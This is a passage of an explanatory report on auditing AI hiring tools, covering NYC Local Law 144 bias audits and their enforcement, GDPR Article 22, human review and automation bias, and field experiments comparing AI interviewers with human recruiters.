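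Bommasani and colleagues later studied outcomes for real applicants, under an agreement that gave pymetrics no power to edit or veto their research. Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But when analysed separately, 10.6% of positions had a statistically significant ratio below 0.80 for Black applicants, and 5.3% did for Asian applicants. About 26% of applications from Black applicants went to such positions. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants to those positions at the same rate as the most favoured group, about 40,800 more applications would have gone forward.

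These figures cover only the minority of applicants who reported their race. The earlier auditors may still have been right, because the code can work as described and still produce gaps. A model that meets the four-fifths rule on a test sample can fail it with actual applicants.

The averages looked better than many of the individual positions because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, gives the example of a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs, in Dunham's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (2026). With invented numbers, the results might be:

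| | Group A advanced | Group B advanced | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 400 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 | 0.67 |
| Finance | 600 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 | 0.67 |
| Both together | 1,000 of 2,000 | 1,000 of 2,000 | 1.00 |

Pooling applicants across jobs can also create a gap between groups that doesn't exist within any one job. Suppose a tool advances 80% of warehouse applicants and 20% of finance applicants, whatever their group. If 80% of group A apply to the warehouse and 20% to finance, and group B does the reverse, the pooled rates are 68% for group A and 32% for group B, a ratio of 0.47.

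In January 2021 HireVue said that an audit by ORCAA, a consultancy founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, had found that its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. The announcement was broader than the audit, which had covered only one use of the product, ready-made assessments for early-career candidates. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* examined early public audits and the incentives behind them, and concluded that auditing will not produce accountability on its own. A vendor that commissions an audit can choose the auditor, the question and the wording of the press release, and an auditor known for harsh verdicts may struggle to find clients.

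### Local Law 144, step by step

New York City was the first place to make such audits compulsory. Under City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an employer may not use a covered tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The process has six steps:

1. The employer decides whether the law covers its tool. A covered tool uses machine learning or similar techniques to produce a score, ranking, category or recommendation. The employer must also rely on that output alone, give it more weight than any other factor, or use it to overrule other conclusions.
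2. The employer or vendor finds an auditor. The auditor can't have helped to build, distribute or use the tool, and can't have a job with the employer or vendor or a financial interest in either. The client can still pay for the audit.
3. The auditor gets data from the tool's past use, which may come from several employers. An employer can rely on other employers' data if it has contributed its own or has never used the tool. If there is too little real data, the auditor may use test data and must explain where it came from.
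4. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Asian women.
5. The employer publishes a summary on its website with the numbers of applicants, the rates, the ratios and the number of people whose race or sex is unknown.
6. The employer gives applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice. A general notice on its careers page is enough. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

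The weighting test in the first step has odd results. It covers a score that counts for 40% of a decision alongside two other factors at 30% each, but not one that counts for 50% alongside a single other factor at 50%, even though the second score has more influence.

For a tool that advances or rejects people, the auditor compares selection rates. For a tool that only gives scores, the auditor uses a substitute:

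scoring rate = share of a group that scores above the median of all applicants,

impact ratio = group's scoring rate / highest group's scoring rate.

The law sets no minimum ratio. In the city's example of a tool that scores "culture fit", 25% of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75% in the highest-scoring groups, a ratio of 0.33. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though other discrimination laws would still apply.

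The required calculations also leave out age and disability, two of the main issues in Mobley's case against Workday. iTutorGroup's alleged age limits would probably fall outside the law, which covers only tools in which a computer helps to choose the inputs or their weights. The auditor also doesn't have to check whether the score predicts job performance, so a tool that picked applicants at random would tend to get excellent ratios.

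### Where the ratio misleads

The median is a convenient cut-off for an auditor, but few employers with many applicants advance half of them. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two groups:

| Who advances | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone above the median | 520 (52%) | 480 (48%) | 0.92 |
| The top 10% | 120 (12%) | 80 (8%) | 0.67 |

The employer would publish a ratio of 0.92 for a process that fails the four-fifths rule. If both groups' scores follow bell curves, this happens when group A's scores are about 11% more spread out than group B's, a difference the published figures would not show. An auditor who knows the employer's real cut-off can use it to calculate the ratio. A vendor whose customers use different cut-offs could publish the ratio for several, such as the top 10%, 25% and 50%.

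Low ratios can mislead too. The law's combined race and sex categories make 14 groups. If a neutral tool advances half of all applicants and each group has 100 members, chance will typically produce a lowest ratio of about 0.71. In another of the city's examples, Native American women have a ratio of 0.79 because the tool selected 7 of 17. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

The rule lets auditors omit the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data if they still report the group's numbers. This avoids some false alarms, but it can leave the smallest groups without a ratio year after year. A significance test, or data from several years of the same job, would handle small groups better.

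### What employers published

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers a few months after enforcement began. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers hadn't necessarily broken the law, because they might not have used such a tool, might have decided that theirs wasn't covered, or might have posted the report somewhere hard to find. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell why no report was found.

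Employers also have a reason not to publish. The city can fine them up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit could cost far more, and a published ratio of 0.60 would help the plaintiffs. Employers with bad results are therefore probably the least likely to publish them, so the published ratios may be better than typical ones.

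Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours collecting all the audits they could find up to early November 2024. The 116 audits were in 44 reports from 31 organisations, and the employers included only about 2% of the Fortune 500. The researchers could match only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 with a report for 2024, although the law requires an annual audit for tools that remain in use.

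In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.80. All of these low ratios involved race, alone or combined with sex. In the early reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of ratios were above 0.80. The two figures are compatible because a full audit has 23 ratios. If each has a 4% chance of being below 0.80, independently of the others, 61% of audits will contain at least one low ratio. Some of the low ratios surely reflect small groups, so 53% is a poor estimate of the share of tools that discriminate.

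Missing data create uncertainty in both directions. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has n known applicants, of whom s advanced, and x applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between

s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x).

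Suppose the tool advanced 100 of the 200 applicants known to be Black, the highest rate for any group is also 50%, and the race of another 100 applicants is unknown. The published ratio is 1.00. If all 100 were Black, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.67 to 1.33, depending on how many of them advanced.

On this assumption, 70% of the published ratios could really be below 0.80. The assumption is extreme, because the unknown applicants can't all belong to every group at once. When Gerchick and colleagues instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. That is still a worst case, because it allows for the tool having rejected all of a group's unknown members.

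The data behind some audits had little to do with the employer that published them. Reports on HireVue tools from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to contain results from the same underlying analyses. The law allows this kind of pooling, but readers can't tell how much of the data came from each employer. Some audits that used test data were worse. In at least one, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores put about half of each group above the median regardless of how the real tool behaves, so the audit was bound to produce a favorable result.

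Vendors and auditors nevertheless drew broad conclusions. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured that no biases influenced its screening features. One auditor passed tools even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

Two of the six researchers worked for the ACLU, which has filed complaints against vendors. But the team published its data and code, so anyone can check the counts.

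### Enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on how New York City had enforced the law in the law's first two years. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) recounts that the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the way employers had posted the results.

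All 32 companies had already published audits, so they were presumably among the more willing to comply. The review did not include employers that use a covered tool but publish no audit, and they may be the larger problem.

The DCWP relied mainly on complaints and received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the system by calling the city's 311 hotline with complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. (Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells audits under the law and carried out the audits with the repeated HireVue results.) The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but the small number of complaints is weak support for that view because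 most of the test calls never reached it.

The DCWP accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, check whether employers repeat their audits each year, and consult the city's technology office. According to Timko and Schmidt, it declined to look for violations beyond those in complaints, to find out why complaints are so rare, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

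The department has since changed more than the law. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. In October 2026 Levine set out an AI strategy that stresses enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

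It is unclear whether Levine will reverse the decision to wait for complaints. The audit requirements appear to be the same as in 2023. City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees but doesn't change the audit requirements. Connecticut's new law, which borrows from New York's, requires notices but not audits, though Washington Legal Foundation notes that courts there may consider an employer's anti-bias testing when judging a discrimination claim.

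### What a fuller audit would cover

The psychologists Richard Landers and Tara Behrend proposed a much broader audit, with 12 components, in *Auditing the AI Auditors* (*American Psychologist*, 2023). Six components concern the model's source data, design, development, features, processes and outputs. Three concern how users, the people affected and outside observers understand the tool. The last three, which apply throughout, are cultural context, respect for persons, and the soundness of the research behind the developer's claims. An audit for Local Law 144 examines only part of one of these components, the outputs.

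Validity is central to professional standards for employment tests, but *Fairness Is Not Enough* criticises current audits for often assuming that the tool is competent. It also describes a study of age discrimination by Sariola and colleagues, in which models that had looked unbiased showed a 10-point disparity after the researchers corrected the biased labels used to test them.

For a hiring tool, these ideas lead to roughly the following audit:

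| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Does the score predict job performance? | A comparison with the performance of people whose records did not train the tool, and a check of the labels for bias |
| Is the score stable? | The same application scored twice, and again in another file format |
| Does group membership change the score? | Name swaps and changes to other cues, in the employer's own prompt or settings |
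| Do selection rates differ? | Ratios and significance tests for each job at the real cut-off, with age included |
| Could missing data change the answer? | The range of possible ratios, and the rate for applicants who did not give their race or sex |
| How do recruiters use the score? | Records of who advanced and when recruiters overrode the tool |

Age would be fairly easy to add to a bias audit, because an employer can estimate it from graduation dates. Disability is harder to add because many applicants don't disclose it, and an average over people who are deaf, dyslexic or depressed could hide a serious problem for any one of those groups. Testing the tool with people who have particular disabilities would reveal more than a ratio would.

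Few employers could do all this alone. It would make sense for vendors to pay for the validity research and for employers to report selection rates from their own use. Auditors also need enough access to run experiments. Gerchick and colleagues suggest giving them a secure connection that lets them run any test they choose without seeing the model's proprietary details.

### Is a weak audit better than none?

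Weak audits may give false reassurance. An employer with a certificate may stop looking for problems, and applicants may trust a tool that nobody has properly tested. Gerchick and colleagues also cite the risk of "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor picks the data or the model that gives the best numbers. A weak audit requirement may also discourage honest testing if employers avoid the law by declaring that their tools aren't covered.

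Local Law 144 has made employers publish numbers they would otherwise have kept private. Without it, Gerchick's team would have had almost nothing to analyse. Anyone can read a New York audit and ask why a ratio is low, whereas Mobley's lawyers can't see Workday's internal tests. On balance, a weak audit is better than none as long as the numbers are public and nobody treats them as proof of fairness. It does harm when a vendor uses it to end a customer's questions, or when a court gives it the same weight as a serious study.

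Some improvements would cost very little. The city could require separate figures for each job and ban made-up scores. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers file each audit with the regulator before they use the tool, and that the regulator publish them all on one website. If employers that consider their tools exempt also had to file a short explanation, the city would have a list of companies to check without waiting for a complaint.

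## Human review, and how recruiters compare with the tools

An employer can sometimes avoid the rules on selection tools by having a person make the final decision. New York's audit law and California's new privacy rules, for example, apply only if the software has enough influence on the decision. Many people also see a human reviewer as the main safeguard against a tool's mistakes.

Human review is meaningful if the reviewer has:

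- information, including the application itself and ideally something that the tool could not use;
- time to read it;
- authority to change the result;
- willingness to depart from the score when the evidence points the other way.

The manager in the ICO's case study, who glances at red-rated candidates before rejecting them, has the authority but doesn't take the time. A recruiter who opens only the top of a ranked list may review those candidates carefully, but nobody reviews the rest.

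In the example with 1,000 applicants, the tool advances 300 people. Suppose a perfect recruiter reviews them and removes the 60 who can't do the job. That leaves 180 of the 600 people in group A (30%) and 60 of the 400 in group B (15%). The impact ratio is still 0.50, and the 160 able people whom the tool rejected remain rejected. To find them all, the recruiter would have to read the other 700 applications, which would take 58 hours at five minutes each. Reading a random 100 of them would take about a day and should identify about 23 able people, enough to show the employer that the tool misses many.

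### Where the law draws the line

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions "based solely on automated processing", as Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* explains. The regulation's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. An organisation may make such decisions only in limited cases, such as with the person's explicit consent, and the person can then ask for a human to step in. The EU's Court of Justice reads the article as a ban in principle, according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, so it applies even if applicants don't invoke it.

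Article 22 applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and the CJEU has made it harder for an employer to avoid the rule by having someone approve each result. In the SCHUFA ruling, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the court treated a credit agency's score as a decision in itself when a bank "draws strongly" on it. If only the bank's refusal to lend had counted as a decision, the agency could have escaped Article 22 by calling its score mere preparation. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's concern about "a lacuna in legal protection".

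Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duty to comply therefore falls on both the company that produces the score and the one that uses it. The vendor of a selection tool could be in the same position as the credit agency.

It is still unclear when an employer "draws strongly" on a score, as Mondaq also notes. In the SCHUFA case, a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases", which Verfassungsblog (2023) describes as a finding of fact. An employer's own records would therefore matter. If they showed that recruiters had advanced only 5 of 700 low-scoring applicants, the employer would struggle to show that the recruiters made the decisions. But recruiters might also rarely disagree with a tool because it is usually right. A better check would be to give them invented applications with deliberately wrong scores and count how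 many they catch.

From December 2027, the EU AI Act will require vendors to design selection tools so that the people overseeing them can understand the tools' limits, disregard their results and stay alert to over-reliance, the tendency to follow a recommendation even when it is wrong. Employers will have to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The act sets no minimum time for reading an application.

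### Does a human in the loop remove the tool's bias?

The case for relying on a human reviewer, or "human in the loop", runs roughly as follows:

1. A person reviews every decision that the tool's bias could affect.
2. The reviewer can recognise a biased score.
3. The reviewer then departs from it.
4. The reviewer's changes are less biased than the scores they replace.
5. The final decisions are therefore less biased than the tool's.

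Recruiters who read only the top of a list don't review every applicant. Even if they did, it is doubtful that they would notice a tool's bias, because bias is a pattern across many applicants. If a tool takes 5 points off everyone in group B, a reviewer sees a score of 58 for an applicant who should have scored 63, and nothing in the file looks wrong. Karvonen and Marks found that an LLM's stated reasons may not reveal the bias either.

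Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether people depart from biased recommendations. Their 528 participants completed 1,526 hiring scenarios for 16 occupations, half well paid, such as nurse practitioner, and half badly paid, such as housekeeper. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three people to interview. All the candidates were men, and their names and memberships of student and ethnic organisations indicated their race. The researchers had checked beforehand that the work histories they compared were about equally good.

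Each participant saw four kinds of recommendation from a simulated AI:

- none;
- neutral, with one White and one non-White candidate recommended;
- moderately biased, at rates based on tests of real models;
- severely biased, with only White or only non-White candidates recommended.

For some participants, the bias matched common stereotypes, favouring White candidates for well-paid jobs and other candidates for badly paid ones. For the rest, the bias was reversed.

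When participants saw no recommendations or neutral ones, they chose White and non-White candidates equally often. When the recommendations were biased, they chose the favoured group up to 90% of the time, whichever group it was. Previous experience of hiring or AI made no clear difference. Participants' opinions of the recommendations mattered, but even people who thought them poor or unimportant followed them in some conditions. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) cites similar evidence that experienced recruiters who say they are sceptical of AI may still accept its inconsistent advice.

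Taking an implicit association test first, a timed sorting task meant to reveal unconscious associations, made participants 13% more likely to choose candidates who went against the stereotype. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes this as a 13% drop in bias, which is not quite the same thing. Either way, the effect is small compared with that of the recommendations.

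The candidates were about equally good, so participants could use the AI's advice to break a tie without choosing a worse candidate. The experiment therefore doesn't show that they would have followed the advice if another candidate had been clearly better. It also involved no real jobs. But a reviewer who defers to the tool only in close cases can still pass on much of its bias.

### Managers who overrule a test

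The fourth premise assumes that reviewers depart from a score for good reasons. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied this at 15 companies that hired for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The companies had introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. They encouraged managers to consider the rating but let them hire whoever they wanted. Half of the workers who left did so within 99 days, so the companies cared a great deal about how long people stayed.

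Introducing the test increased the time people stayed by about 25%. Hoffman and colleagues then compared 445 managers by how often they made exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went without a job:

exception rate = [Y × g + R × (g + y)] / largest possible total,

where Y and R are the numbers of yellow and red applicants hired, and g and y are the numbers of green and yellow applicants not hired. Suppose 10 green, 5 yellow and 5 red applicants compete for four jobs, and the manager hires three greens and one yellow. Seven greens miss out, so the total is 1 × 7 = 7. The largest possible total comes from hiring four reds, which gives 4 × (10 + 5) = 60. The exception rate is 7/60, or about 12%. The average in the study was 22%.

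Managers who made more exceptions to the test's recommendations hired people who left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with about 6% less time in the job. This suggests that managers did not make exceptions only when they knew something useful that the test had missed. Where individuals could be compared, green and yellow applicants whom a manager first passed over and later hired stayed 12% to 14% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them. The exceptions did not seem to produce faster workers either, though only six companies had data on output.

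The study was not an experiment, and its data didn't include job offers. Some managers may have hired yellow applicants only after green ones turned them down. The result held when Hoffman and colleagues looked only at cases with enough green applicants to fill every job, which makes this explanation less likely. They call the managers "biased or mistaken", but that phrase covers any poor judgment, and the study doesn't show whether the exceptions favoured one race or sex. Managers may also have more useful knowledge when the job is complex or when they will supervise the person themselves.

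Many of these managers rejected good advice, unlike Wilson's participants, who followed bad advice. A reviewer helps only by disagreeing with the tool when it is wrong. In the example with 1,000 applicants, the tool's decisions match the labels 780 times. If a recruiter reverses 100 decisions at random, about 78 matches are lost and 22 gained, which leaves about 724. Reversals increase the number of matches only if more than half of them are correct.

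### Three studies of real hiring

Field experiments compare AI with recruiters more directly. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment with PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits customer-service staff in the Philippines for large American and European firms. Between March and June 2025, the company randomly assigned 67,056 applications to an interview with a recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The AI followed the same interview guide as the recruiters. Recruiters made all the hiring decisions, so the experiment tested AI only as an interviewer.

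For *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) advertised three technology jobs in the United States in 2024 and randomly assigned 3,296 applicants to a recorded interview, a live interview on Zoom or no interview. In a recorded interview, the applicant answers set questions alone. To test how a widely used commercial tool evaluates applicants, they had the tool and professional recruiters separately score 1,019 completed interviews. The tool used only the transcripts.

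*Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, 2024) reported two earlier experiments in technology recruitment, one on applicants and one on the people who evaluate them.

### Who stays in the process

In the 2026 experiment, 85% of applicants with no interview confirmed they were still interested, 68% of those invited to a live interview took part, and only 40% of those invited to a recorded interview completed it. The best-qualified applicants dropped out at similar rates. Women were 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview. The comparison with live interviews is less certain because only 94 people were invited to one.

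AI assessment was probably not the main reason, because telling applicants that AI rather than people would score a recorded interview lowered completion by only 3 points, which could be due to chance. In a separate survey experiment, 606 people with suitable skills thought recorded interviews were less fair than live ones and expected to face more competition. These results are compatible with the earlier finding that women were more willing to complete an application when AI would assess it, because a tool's effect on who applies can depend on the format as much as on whether AI or a person assesses applicants.

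In the Philippines, 78% of applicants offered a choice of interviewer picked the AI. That figure may overstate its popularity, because the AI phoned applicants who had not chosen in time and asked them to decide. About 5% of AI interviews ended because the applicant did not want to talk to a machine, and another 7% had technical failures.

Applicants with lower test scores were more likely to choose the AI interviewer. In a follow-up study described in Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*, Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi modelled what happens if employers notice such patterns. In the model, weaker applicants then do worse than if the employer had assigned interviewers at random. An employer that offers a choice should therefore hide each applicant's choice from the people who make the hiring decision.

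### Who is selected

Avery and colleagues found that the tool gave women and under-represented racial minorities (mainly Black and Hispanic applicants) higher scores than the recruiters did. The last column below converts the sex differences to impact ratios and is not from their study.

| | Men | Under-represented minorities | Lower impact ratio by sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone scored | 59% | 32% | |
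| Recruiters' top 25% | 63% | 30% | 0.85 (women) |
| AI tool's top 25% | 48% | 37% | 0.64 (men) |

The tool produced a more diverse shortlist than the recruiters did, but it selected men at well below four-fifths of the rate for women. The recruiters' shortlist would have passed the four-fifths test. The women may have given better interviews, or the tool may have favoured something about how they spoke, and we can't tell which from the shortlists alone.

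Recruiters can also change their judgments when they see a tool's scores. In the second of the earlier experiments, 500 people who worked in technology evaluated applications. *How AI recruitment reduces gender bias in traditionally male-dominated workplaces*, an article by the vendor Sapia.ai, reports that evaluators who saw the applicant's sex but no AI score chose more men. Those who saw both, or didn't see the sex, chose men and women equally. The paper's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Might AI boost gender diversity?* (2023), says that the tool would reduce the number of women selected only if it were substantially biased against them.

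These evaluators and Wilson's participants may both have let a score settle choices they found difficult. The evaluators' score was fair and weakened their preference for men, though hiding the applicant's sex worked just as well. The score Wilson's participants saw was biased, and it created a preference they hadn't shown before.

### How they do afterwards

Jabarian and Henkel followed applicants through to their first month at work:

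| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 13,557 | 40,103 |
| Received an offer | 1,179 (8.7%) | 3,904 (9.7%) |
| Started the job | 763 (5.6%) | 2,653 (6.6%) |
| Still employed after a month | 626 (4.6%) | 2,172 (5.4%) |
| Share of starters still employed after a month | 82% | 82% |

Applicants with an AI interviewer were 12% more likely to get an offer and 17% more likely to start the job and still be there a month later. But the last row shows that those who started were no more likely to stay. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* says they were 6% more likely to stay, but the paper's figure covers everyone who accepted an offer, including people who never started. The AI helped the company hire more people from the same pool, with no sign that they were worse. Jabarian and Henkel's 2026 version of the paper adds that the hired workers' productivity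 did not decline.

The AI interviews covered more topics, 6.8 on average compared with 5.5, which may have given recruiters more information. However, recruiters judged their own interviews in one group and recordings of the AI's in the other, and they knew which was which. Some of the effect could come from having someone other than the interviewer judge the interview. A fairer comparison would have one recruiter conduct the interview and another judge it. The AI also saves less labour than it seems to, because recruiters took about twice as long to review its interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. After the study, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG.

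Avery and colleagues checked applicants' LinkedIn profiles about a year later for a new job or role, but did not observe anyone's job performance. Applicants whose tool score was one standard deviation higher were 7 percentage points more likely to have a new job or role, compared with 4 points for the recruiters' scores. Both were weak predictors, with the tool's scores accounting for about 2% of the variation and the recruiters' for about 0.6%. Getting a job also depends on what other employers look for. More than 60% of the Fortune 100 used the platform that supplied the tool, so its scores might predict who gets a job partly because other employers used them too.

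### When review adds information

The same study suggests why recruiters' scores were less predictive. Their scores for later answers correlated at more than 0.80 with their score for the first, compared with about 0.5 for the tool. They may have formed an impression early and stuck to it. Their scores also drifted during the day, and scores given later in the day were less predictive.

A reviewer is most likely to add information when the tool has missed or misread something relevant, such as a deaf applicant's answer garbled in the transcript, an employment gap with a good explanation, or a qualification with an unfamiliar foreign name. Reviewers would be less likely to rely too much on the score if they recorded their own judgment before seeing it, though this takes longer.

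Review is more likely to add bias when the extra information is irrelevant to the job, such as a name, a face or a shared hobby. Experiments with matched résumés show that names affect some recruiters' decisions. An employer can find out whether review improves its decisions or adds bias by recording each time a recruiter hires someone the tool rejected, and why, then comparing those hires' performance with that of others. Cowgill's coin flip is a good way to test the opposite case, in which a recruiter would reject someone the tool recommends.

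### Why "better than recruiters on average" is not enough

A tool can find more good workers than recruiters do and still be worse for some applicants. Suppose a job has 1,000 qualified applicants, of whom 900 are hearing and 100 are deaf. Recruiters advance 60% of each group, or 600 people in all. A tool advances 70% of the hearing applicants but, because of transcription errors, only 20% of the deaf applicants, for a total of 650. The employer gets 50 more qualified candidates, but a qualified deaf applicant's chance of advancing is two-thirds lower than with recruiters.

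Recruiters can also be a low standard to judge a tool against. If they advance 60% of able applicants from group A and 30% from group B, a tool that advances 60% and 40% is an improvement, but group B still has good reason to complain. Under US law, the employer would still have to justify the gap in selection rates, even if recruiters would have produced a larger one.

If a tool performs better than recruiters, that is a good reason to use it when the only alternative is to leave the decisions to them. But employers can usually also correct the tool, hide irrelevant information from reviewers, or change how the tool and reviewers work together. The fairest of these options may be better than either the unchanged tool or the recruiters alone.
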